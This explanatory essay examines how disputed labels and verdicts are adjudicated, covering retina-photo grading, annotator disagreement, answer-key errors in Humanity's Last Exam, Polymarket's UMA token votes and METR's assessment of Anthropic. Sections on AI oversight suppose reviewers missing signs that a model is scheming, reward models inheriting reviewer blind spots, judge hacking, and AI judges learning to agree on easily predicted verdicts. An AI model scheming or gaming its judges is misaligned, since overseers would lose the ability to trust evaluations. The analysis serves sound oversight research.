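If the clinic refers patients with moderate disease or worse, this patient sees a specialist only under the discussion rule. None of the rules helps if all three doctors miss the bleed, because the first two doctors agree, so the senior specialist never sees the photograph, and the group has nothing to discuss.

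### What discussion corrected

Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,813 usable photographs separately, then discuss every photograph they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and the table compares their grades with the consensus. Weighted kappa treats a large gap between grades as a worse disagreement than a small one.

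| Grader | Moderate or worse disease found (%) | Weighted kappa with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 74.6 | 0.82 |
| Specialist B | 74.4 | 0.80 |
| Specialist C | 82.1 | 0.91 |
| Majority of the specialists | 88.1 | 0.91 |
| Majority of the ophthalmologists | 83.8 | 0.87 |

The consensus labels showed moderate or worse disease in 210 photographs. The specialists' majority vote had missed 25 of these, 22 of which it graded as completely healthy. In all, discussion changed 113 of the majority's labels, 97 of them to a more severe grade. These changes are hard to see in the kappa of 0.91, because most of the photographs showed healthy eyes and were easy to agree on.

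A specialist also reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. In 69 of them, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. Another 39 involved artifacts, such as dust on the camera lens that looked like disease. The same speck of dust can appear in many photographs, so the errors from artifacts were systematic.

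Some disagreements arose because the official definitions left gaps between grades, and the specialists settled many of these by agreeing on more precise definitions. For a related condition, they had been using different rules about how close to the centre of the retina a deposit had to be. Discussion therefore corrected oversights but also created new rules, and another panel might have chosen different ones.

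The researchers calculated the percentages in the table by treating the consensus as correct, though no independent test confirmed it. The specialists also helped set the standard that the researchers used to score them. Specialist C may have come closest to the consensus by seeing more or by being more persuasive in the discussion.

### How the reference changed a model's score

Krause and colleagues also scored two AI models against both sets of specialist labels. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An older Google model scored 0.952 against the majority vote and 0.942 against the consensus. A new model scored 0.986 against both. The improvement was 0.034 against the majority vote and 0.044 against the consensus, although the models and photographs were the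 same.

The new model also had more training images and a higher resolution, so its improvement was not due to better labels alone. The researchers chose its settings using consensus labels for only 3,737 development images, or 0.22 percent of the total. They did not test whether training on consensus labels would help.

Those models are now outdated, and later work has made adjudication easier. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that panels that settled disagreements through an online tool agreed with the original procedure at kappas of 0.92 to 0.96. Panels that also had a list of features to check needed fewer rounds. The agreement is good evidence that different panels can reach the same labels, but they could still share mistakes.

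Researchers now also use expert adjudication to decide between AI and human annotators. In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026), experts reviewed stroke records on which an AI system and non-expert staff had disagreed. For a score of stroke severity, every expert agreed with the AI system at a kappa of at least 0.82, while agreement with staff was as low as 0.06. These figures exaggerate the difference in overall accuracy because they exclude records that the AI system and the staff labelled the same way. The experts agreed with each other almost perfectly on well-defined entries, such as whether the patient received a clot-dissolving drug, but less well on details of surgical procedures.

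### Disagreement that more ratings did not remove

Discussion works well when someone has missed a spot on a photograph. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) studied a task in which there is often no such detail to miss. Annotators read two sentences, assumed the first was true, and used a slider to show how likely the second was. For example, a woman on a beach is outside, but her being there doesn't show whether her hair is brown.

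The researchers took 100 pairs of sentences from each of five datasets and asked 50 people to rate each pair. After removing unreliable annotators and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. If people differed only through random error, each pair's ratings should form one bell curve around the true answer. For 20 percent of pairs, however, a substantial second group of ratings formed around a different answer. To check that these groups were not accidents, the researchers held back ten ratings for each pair and found that models that allowed several groups generally predicted them at least as well as models with a single curve.

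One such pair turned on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Suppose 60 percent of all possible annotators would say yes. The chance that a majority of three randomly chosen annotators says no is:

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.35

The gold label for this pair would therefore be "no" about a third of the time, and nothing in the dataset would show how easily it could have been "yes". The majority vote of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's new ratings matched the published label on only 65 to 79 percent of pairs, depending on the dataset. Some mismatches may have come from converting slider positions into categories.

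More context did not reduce disagreement either. In another experiment, annotators compared two single words, two sentences, or a whole paragraph and a sentence. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts take more effort to read, so carelessness could explain some of the increase. But carelessness should scatter ratings rather than gather them into separate groups, and the evidence for separate groups was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words.

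Random error alone can't explain these results, but they don't show that both groups were right. A misconception shared by 40 percent of annotators would produce the same pattern.

### Telling mistakes from ambiguity and values

A developer can investigate a disagreement by changing one thing at a time and asking the annotators again. The simplest change is to show each annotator the evidence the others relied on. A doctor who overlooked a microaneurysm will usually change the grade once a colleague points it out. Annotators should answer privately, because someone deferring to a senior colleague looks the same as someone who has recognised a mistake.

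If the disagreement remains, the question may have more than one meaning. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) recommends rewriting an ambiguous sentence once for each meaning and judging each version separately. If annotators who disagreed about the original agree about each new version, the wording caused their disagreement.

A task can also be too hard without being ambiguous. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) attributes disagreement in one language task to annotators struggling to imagine a situation other than the obvious one. It adds that instructions often shrank from dozens of pages to a few phrases as projects moved from experts to untrained crowds. Better training might remove this kind of disagreement.

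When annotators have the same evidence and understand the question the same way, any remaining disagreement probably comes from their values. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found such disagreement among three psychiatrists who graded 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. After practising for 90 minutes with a shared scoring guide, the psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and the risk of harm.

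The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the replies and not between the psychiatrists. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about replies on suicide or hallucinations than about those on attention deficit disorder.

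Agreement was lowest on whether a reply was clear about the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI system and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. This second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging the two scores would give those 163 replies a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right.

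Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had different but coherent ideas of good care. The interviews support this, although three people are too few to show how common each view is in the profession. A stricter scoring guide could have settled whether replies needed a reminder. The scores would then have agreed much better, but only because whoever wrote the guide had made that decision for everyone.

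### Errors in an expert answer key

A gold label can be wrong even when a question has a right answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 2,500 very hard questions that experts wrote for AI models. One to three reviewers looked at each question in the first round. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports on a 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which compared the chemistry and biology answers with published research. The article attributes the errors partly to the review process, in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

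The organisers probably made this worse by rejecting questions that leading AI models could already answer. A question with a wrong answer in the key looks hard, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole exam. Outside experts reviewed each question, several AI models attempted it eight times, and a team of internal experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. For each revision, two teams of experts worked separately on a correction, and the internal experts chose one or combined them. They marked the remaining 689 questions, more than a quarter of the exam, as uncertain.

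Eight AI models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected exam. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. The old key had thus made the models look less capable than they were. Some of the gain may be circular, however, because the adjudicators saw AI models' answers while deciding what to correct, which could have biased the new key towards those answers. Many of the 1,143 revisions may only have clarified a question's wording, so that total is not a count of wrong answers.

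### Agreement about open-ended AI work

Experts who grade open-ended AI work rarely have an answer key, even a faulty one. The table gives agreement figures from three 2026 papers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, physicians marked AI answers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, scientists judged individual criticisms from peer reviews written by people and by AI. In *MedSkillAudit*, two experts rated 75 "skills", add-ons that equip AI agents for medical research tasks.

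| What the experts judged | Same verdict (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an AI answer to a clinical question was correct | 80–89 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Whether a reviewer's criticism was correct | 85.8 | 0.28 |
| Whether the criticism had enough evidence behind it | 88.0 | 0.12 |
| How significant the criticism was | 59.9 | 0.31 |
| Which rank an AI agent's skill deserved | 37.3 | 0.27 |

Because the scientists gave most criticisms the same verdict, their 85.8 percent agreement on correctness corresponds to a kappa of only 0.28. Another measure in the same paper, which defines chance agreement differently, gives 0.82 for the same judgments. Whether expert graders' agreement counts as "almost perfect" can therefore depend on which measure the researchers used.

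Measured agreement also depends on how a study defines it. *DIYHealth Suite* (2026) reports kappas mostly above 0.6 among experts who ranked six AI answers. But it counts ranks one place apart as agreement, so two experts who disagree about which answer is best can count as agreeing completely.

Low agreement between raters can make an evaluation useless for comparing systems. In a small study, *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts' scores for the same work differed by 0.67 points on average, while the scores of the two kinds of AI system being compared differed by only 0.39.

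Disagreement between experts can also lower the standard for automated graders. *MedSkillAudit* suggests that an AI grader is good enough for a first review if it differs from the experts about as much as they differ from each other. Its two experts differed by 13.8 points on average, so an AI grader could meet this standard and still grade poorly.

### One label or the whole distribution

Many researchers still prefer one adjudicated label because some disagreements are errors rather than reasonable differences of opinion. In the eye photographs, for example, a doctor might mistake dust for disease, and a model trained on every doctor's original grades would learn this mistake along with the correct grades. A single label is also simple to use and lets developers report a single accuracy score.

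Pavlick and Kwiatkowski would instead judge models by how well they predict the full range of human answers. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) also treats disagreement as a property of the population rather than a fault in the data. Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that learn from experts' disagreements instead of averaging them away.

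The choice affects what a model learns about its own uncertainty. Let q be the share of "yes" in the labels for a question and p the probability that the model gives to "yes". Developers commonly train the model to make this quantity, called cross-entropy, as small as possible:

loss = −q × log(p) − (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

The loss is smallest when p equals q. If 60 percent of annotators say yes and the developer keeps every vote, q is 0.6 and training moves p towards 0.6. If the developer keeps only the majority label, q is 1 and training pushes p towards 1, just as it would if every annotator had said yes.

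A model trained on single labels does not reliably learn which questions people dispute. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested BERT, a leading language model at the time, on sentence pairs where it had predicted the most common human answer. Its confidence was sometimes high when people were split and low when they agreed.

The main drawback of keeping the distribution is that it takes many annotators. An estimate that 60 percent of people would say yes has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five annotators and 7 points with 50. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski paid 1.5 cents a rating, so 50 ratings of one pair cost 75 cents. Recchia and colleagues paid their freelancers $17.50 a question, and 50 ratings at that rate would cost $875.

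To save money on training data, a developer could collect one label per item from a randomly chosen annotator. Over many similar items, a model could still learn that people split about 60 to 40. But the developer could not tell which labels were mistakes, and would still need many ratings of each item in the test set.

Asking an AI judge the same question many times is much cheaper but does not produce a distribution of human opinion. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that repeated verdicts from one model mostly repeated its errors. A small model was right 46.3 percent of the time with one vote and 48.2 percent with five. In one model family, even the stronger judges reversed 12 to 15 percent of their verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. A model trained on one judge's labels could learn the same errors and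 sensitivity to order.

A dataset that keeps every vote still needs an adjudicator to decide whose votes count. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski excluded 14 annotators whose ratings rarely matched other people's. Including them did not change the main findings, but in another project the same rule could exclude a minority with a reasonable view.

The best compromise is probably to correct demonstrable mistakes, keep the remaining disagreement, and store every original label with the annotator's reasons. Storing the individual labels lets a developer calculate a single label later without permanently losing the information in them.

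### Contested verdicts in AI oversight

Suppose three reviewers read the research agent's paper on whether the next model is scheming. Two approve it, and the third objects that the file name could have revealed the test. A senior researcher sides with the majority, and the company records the paper as "sound". A reward model trained on that label learns to treat such papers as being as safe as those all three reviewers approved. The executive who decides on the release may not learn that anyone objected.

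If the same researcher settles every dispute and never considers file names important, the reward model will learn this habit. If that researcher also labelled the test questions, the reward model will score well on them, and the company may not notice the problem. Krause and colleagues needed a second set of labels to see that their older model was weaker than it had seemed. An AI company should likewise have different people adjudicate the training and test labels, and should tell whoever approves a release how the reviewers split and why any of them objected.

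The comparison with medical labels is limited in two ways. A doctor who doubts a photograph can often order another scan or examine the patient again, whereas reviewers may have no further evidence about the model before the release decision. A photograph of an eye also does not change in response to doctors' mistakes, whereas training a model on reviewers' verdicts can lead to judge hacking.

Even with a record of the disagreement, the company would still have to judge whether the objection about the file name was correct. A vote of two reviewers in favour and one against does not mean that the model has a one-in-three chance of scheming.

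## Token-holder votes on disputed Polymarket bets

A disputed answer on Polymarket moves money within days, whereas a disputed label may take months to affect a model. Polymarket is one of the world's largest prediction markets, where people bet on future events by trading contracts. A "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so somebody has to decide whether it happened. When bettors cannot agree, Polymarket leaves the decision to anonymous holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. The company says it uses this system to avoid "relying on a single centralized decision maker" (quoted in Devor, 2026, *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*).

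### From a proposed answer to a vote

Polymarket sets out the steps in its rules:

1. Once the outcome seems known, anyone may propose an answer by putting down a deposit, usually $750.
2. For two hours, anyone else may dispute the answer by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the deposit back with a reward.
3. After a first dispute, someone proposes an answer again, and others have another chance to dispute it.
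4. After a second dispute, UMA holders debate the evidence on the chat service Discord for a day or two, then vote for about 48 hours.

Bets on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall skip all this, because an automatic price feed settles them.

Few bets reach a token-holder vote. About 1.5 percent of proposals draw a dispute, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), and Polymarket told Devor that only 0.21 percent of its markets had gone to a vote in the previous year. Many disputes are routine. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 54 percent of the disputes in its records ended in a verdict that the proposal had come too early.

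Holders get one vote for each token they have "staked", or locked up in the voting system. UMA's *DVM 2.0* describes the version launched in 2023, in which 65 percent of all staked tokens must back the same answer. If they don't, the question goes to another round of voting.

### Rewards for joining the majority

At launch, a holder who voted for the losing answer, or did not vote, lost 0.1 percent of their stake. The holders who voted for the winning answer shared this money. Suppose 80 percent of the staked tokens back the winner. A holder with $10,000 staked gains $2.50 by being on the winning side and loses $10 by being on the other. If q is the chance that "yes" wins, and a "no" win would be by the same margin, then:

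expected gain from voting yes = q × 2.50 − (1 − q) × 10

expected gain from voting no = (1 − q) × 2.50 − q × 10

Voting yes pays better whenever q is above one half. The chance that "yes" is *true* matters only if it affects how other people vote.

UMA expects token holders to vote for the truth because, according to its *DVM 2.0 FAQ*, that is the answer voters who are not colluding are most likely to agree on. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating. Asked to meet a stranger somewhere in New York, many people would pick Times Square at noon because they expect the stranger to pick it too. Votes stay secret until voting closes so that voters can't copy each other.

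Hochgürtel and the Oxford law professor Horst Eidenmueller object in *Guessing Is Not Judging* (2026) that this works worst when the answer isn't obvious, which is usually when disputes arise. When voters believe that most of the others share a prejudice or a misreading, each does best by voting in line with it, so the result can be "perfectly stable and perfectly wrong".

Secret voting doesn't stop people from announcing their votes. In March 2026, bettors had staked about $12 million on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping that month. Trump had told reporters that they had spoken, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. Devor reports that the odds of "yes" climbed to 96.5 percent without any fresh news, apparently because a holder with about 10 percent of the vote had announced a "yes" on Discord. Polymarket then published a clarification that there was no consensus among credible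 reports. Dozens of voters switched, and "no" won. Both announcements gave voters a better idea of how the majority would vote, without adding any evidence of a conversation.

### The Ukraine minerals bet

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Liu and colleagues report that someone proposed "yes" although no qualifying agreement existed, and that the final result was still "yes" after others challenged the proposal. According to Web3 Is Going Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, one large token holder cast a substantial number of the "yes" votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result had gone against its users' expectations but did not refund them.

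Voters could see that there was no deal, and they could have answered that the proposal was too early, as they often do, so the wording was not the main problem. The incentives are a likelier cause, and they could have misled voters in two ways. The large holder may have bet on "yes", though the published accounts do not establish this. Or other voters may have expected the large holder's side to win and joined it to avoid the penalty. A holder with less than 65 percent of the staked tokens needs such followers.

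Liu and colleagues explain how someone could profit from a false result. Once the true answer is clear, contracts on the wrong answer cost almost nothing. A million of them at 2 cents each would cost $20,000 and pay $1 million if voters chose that answer.

### Whether Zelenskyy wore a suit

Another market asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* puts the trading at $242 million. More than 57 percent of that came in the last six days, after the bet should have been settled. By then everybody could see photographs of the outfit, so traders were largely betting on what the voters would call it. The first answer was "yes", but it was changed to "no" after nine days and several disputes.

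A menswear expert told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people would not think of it as one, so either answer was defensible. UMA's voters had decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, which gave them a respectable reason to vote "no" again and helped them predict how others would vote.

Some losing bettors accused large token holders of manipulating the result. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, replied that there was "no evidence of manipulation of UMA", and The Defiant also found no proof. Honest voters with no bets could have reached the same verdict. The remedy for this kind of dispute is a more precise question, for instance one that defines whether a matching jacket and trousers count as a suit.

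Wording has caused several other large disputes:

- Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a disagreement over whether Polymarket's American platform was "live" when only a small group of testers could use it.
- A $345 million bet on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement was "permanent", as Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*, reports.
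- The company Strategy sold bitcoin in the last days of May 2026 but disclosed it on June 1. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) explains that traders disagreed over whether a bet on a sale "by May 31" also required the news to be public by then.

Showing the rules and the evidence to people who hold neither bets nor tokens can help separate bad incentives from bad wording. If they agree with each other but not with the vote, the incentives are probably the problem. If they are also divided, the question needs rewriting or there is too little evidence to settle it.

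### Who casts the votes

Votes and bets are recorded on public blockchains, so journalists could check who was voting. Osipovich and Kessler (2026) did this for the Wall Street Journal in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, and Chepkova (2026) summarises the results in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets (anonymous cryptocurrency accounts) had more than half the voting power. At least 60 percent of active voters were linked to Polymarket accounts, and in roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the outcome.

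Nicole and Pogkas's Bloomberg article, *Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions*, covers a longer period. Nine wallets cast about half of all votes in Polymarket disputes over three years, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. Fewer than nine people may own these wallets, since one person can own several. In 2025, The Defiant put the ten largest voters' holdings at about 30 percent of average turnout. Voting power may have become more concentrated since then, but the measures are too different to be sure.

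Devor found far more conflicts of interest than the Wall Street Journal did. In a random sample of 50 disputes, 36 (72 percent) had voters with live bets on the outcome, and in every case they voted the way they had bet. The margin of error is about 12 points, so chance cannot explain the difference from the Journal's figure of one in five. The two analyses probably covered different periods or matched wallets to bettors differently. Both could also miss voters who bet from a separate wallet.

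Voting in line with a bet does not prove dishonesty, because someone who sincerely expects "yes" will both bet on it and vote for it. Researchers had the same trouble separating favouritism from taste in figure skating, though here a voter can gain without trading votes. A better test would compare the votes of people with bets to those of other voters in the same dispute. Lambur told Devor that the conflicted votes had not changed any result. That may be right as a matter of vote counts, but it leaves out how a large holder's announcement can affect everyone else.

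A prominent voter known as Scout, whom the group UMA.rocks removed over allegations of manipulation, admitted to regularly voting on bets they had a stake in. Scout argued that the alternative would be "morons with no conflict of interest". Scout has a point, since the people who follow a question closely enough to judge it are often the ones who bet on it. That is a reason to let bettors give evidence, but it doesn't justify letting them decide the outcome.

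### What it costs to vote dishonestly

Polymarket's defence is that voters lose money for incorrect votes whatever bets they hold. But at the launch rate, a holder with $1 million staked loses only $1,000 for voting on the losing side, and a modest bet could win more than that. A holder who pushes through a false answer loses nothing, because that answer becomes the official one and the holders who voted for the truth pay the penalty instead.

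UMA relies more on a second deterrent, the threat to the attacker's own holdings. If someone bought or bribed enough votes to corrupt a result, the token should become worthless. UMA concedes in its FAQ that this is "probably not entirely true", because attackers could sell some tokens before the price collapsed. It therefore makes holders wait seven days to withdraw their stake.

The deterrent also depends on the tokens being worth a lot. In May 2026 they traded at about 51 cents, down 98 percent from their peak. The Defiant's 2025 figures imply that voters used about 22 million tokens in an average vote. At 51 cents, those would be worth about $11 million, and 65 percent of them about $7 million. Buying that many would drive up the price, and trading volume overstates what anyone could win because the same contract is traded many times. Even so, $7 million is not much protection for markets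 with hundreds of millions of dollars in trading.

Liu and colleagues propose tying the stake to the temptation. If an attacker could gain G from a false result and needs a share s of the stake to control the vote, the total stake W behind that vote must satisfy:

s × W ≥ G

For a gain of $1 million and a share of 65 percent, W must be at least $1.54 million. Voters who backed an objectively false answer could lose all of the stake behind their votes instead of 0.1 percent, and the money would compensate the traders they had harmed. Liu and colleagues prove that manipulation would then be unprofitable. In simulations with past disputes that assumed a middling cost of checking the evidence, 99 percent of the markets that the system accepted needed at most about $120 each in rewards to attract enough voters.

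But somebody has to determine that an answer was objectively false. In this design, anyone who thinks the vote was wrong can pay a deposit to have a trusted reviewer check it. The proof assumes that this reviewer gets it right, so the design still depends on a trusted adjudicator, although for far fewer cases.

### Changes since the reports, and the alternative of staff decisions

The system's main features have survived the criticism. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, July 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of settling bets is open to manipulation. The security firm OpenZeppelin has reviewed software that connects Polymarket's rebuilt contracts to a "managed" version of UMA's system, which gives administrators more control. As of late November, though, Polymarket's rules still sent a bet to a token vote after two disputes.

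Polymarket already acts as a second adjudicator when it chooses to, which gives it more influence than its account of the system suggests. It issued a clarification in the Trump–Xi case, and it once refunded traders because it disagreed with a vote. In the minerals case it also disagreed with the vote but did not refund traders.

Polymarket's rival Kalshi decides disputes itself, under rules filed with the American derivatives regulator. A company spokesperson told Devor that it tries to prevent disputes by writing contracts that cover every possible outcome. Bettors know who made the decision and which regulator to complain to, and staff can correct an obvious error without persuading a majority. But Kalshi must pay people to judge every market, and bettors have to trust a single company. Polymarket's system spreads the work and leaves a public record of votes, which the journalists needed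 to discover how few wallets decide the disputes.

Polymarket also had a legal reason to outsource disputes. Chepkova notes that doing so in 2022 strengthened its claim to be a decentralised offshore platform outside the regulator's reach. Its newer American platform does not use UMA's votes.

### Paying AI reviewers to agree

An AI company that didn't want to trust one employee might ask a hundred reviewers about the research agent's paper and pay those who sided with the majority. A reviewer who noticed the revealing file name would then have to guess how many others had noticed it. If probably only a few had, the reviewer could expect to earn more by approving the paper than by reporting the flaw. Training AI judges to match each other's verdicts creates the same incentive, and the judges could learn to agree on whatever verdict is easiest to predict. The company should reward reviewers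 for catching flaws planted in test papers, or pay them a flat fee.

Removing the single adjudicator would not guarantee that many people made the decision. A few reviewers might handle most of the papers, or most of the AI judges might be copies of one model, much like several wallets with the same owner. The company would then depend on a few judges whom nobody had chosen or held responsible. It should regularly check what share of the vote its most active reviewers cast and whether any verdict would have changed without them.

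An AI company has an easier task than Polymarket in some ways. It knows who its human reviewers are, can exclude anyone who gains from the model's release, and doesn't have to give richer reviewers more votes. It can also specify before the evaluation what behaviour would count as scheming, which would prevent some disputes like the one over the suit. But UMA's voters can answer "too early" and postpone the decision until the outcome is known, while a company has to release its model before it can see how the model behaves in use.

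## Outside assessors of AI companies' private evidence

People who doubt an outside assessor's verdict on an AI company usually can't see all the evidence behind it, because the company shares that evidence on condition that some of it stays secret. By contrast, anyone who doubted UMA's verdict on Zelenskyy's suit could look at the photographs. Although an outside assessor has no power over the company it assesses, the public has no better-informed judgment to rely on.

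METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an unusually detailed example. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It asked whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI helping with the research. If AI speeds up its own development, people have less time to find problems in one model before the next arrives.

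### What METR saw

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and use of AI. METR's own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

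Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR also worked only from records and interviews. It neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

### How METR reached its estimate

The public part of METR's case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

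The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, hardly any speed-up, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this might be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

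Access to unreleased models mattered because, as Mowshowitz points out, the public models alone could fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old pace. The unreleased models made a lasting change in pace seem more likely.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

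In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how a speedup that large could be consistent with progress only doubling. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra assumes two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally:

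rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experimental compute)

With the same experimental compute, labour must rise four-fold to double the rate of progress and nine-fold to triple it. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten-fold, close to what staff reported. Outsiders can still make this kind of check, but the support it gives here is weak because Cotra chose the assumptions and METR itself treated the polls as very loose evidence.

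### What readers must take on trust

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR was also free to publish its main conclusions about risk, though it says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them.

According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting most of the speed-up to AI are also missing. Readers can therefore examine the index and dispute METR's choices, but they must take METR's word that the hidden evidence supports the same estimate and that AI is the main cause of the speed-up.

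Readers need more than METR's honesty to rely on its conclusions, because another honest team might have read the same evidence differently. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The two NeurIPS committees likewise often reached different decisions on the same paper.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he defended them on the same grounds and said the details were also commercially sensitive. The safety argument is plausible, since publishing ways to build AI faster could worsen the problem METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which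 purpose each one served.

METR's right to describe the gaps is still valuable. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redaction was important to its conclusions except those it points out. Without such a statement, readers would not know whether a company had removed a trivial detail or the main objection.

### Disagreeing with the company

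METR depends on Anthropic for access but did not endorse everything the company said. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported at the time. METR also read a private version. In that version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two times and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also called an overall speedup above two times plausible.

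METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two", though the latter is literally true.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. Cotra explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

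Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The review may not have caused this, because Anthropic had already written in the filing that it might soon meet the threshold.

METR had also criticised Anthropic in May, when METR (2026) concluded that the equivalent section of the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and questions that were not detailed enough. METR still received extensive access a few months later, which is good evidence that criticism does not automatically end the relationship. However, METR accepted in November that the risk was low, and nobody knows how a company would treat an assessor who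 said its most valuable model was too dangerous to use.

### Funding and access

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on risk assessments. Relying on donations reduces the risk that companies could influence METR through payment, but METR still depends on them for access.

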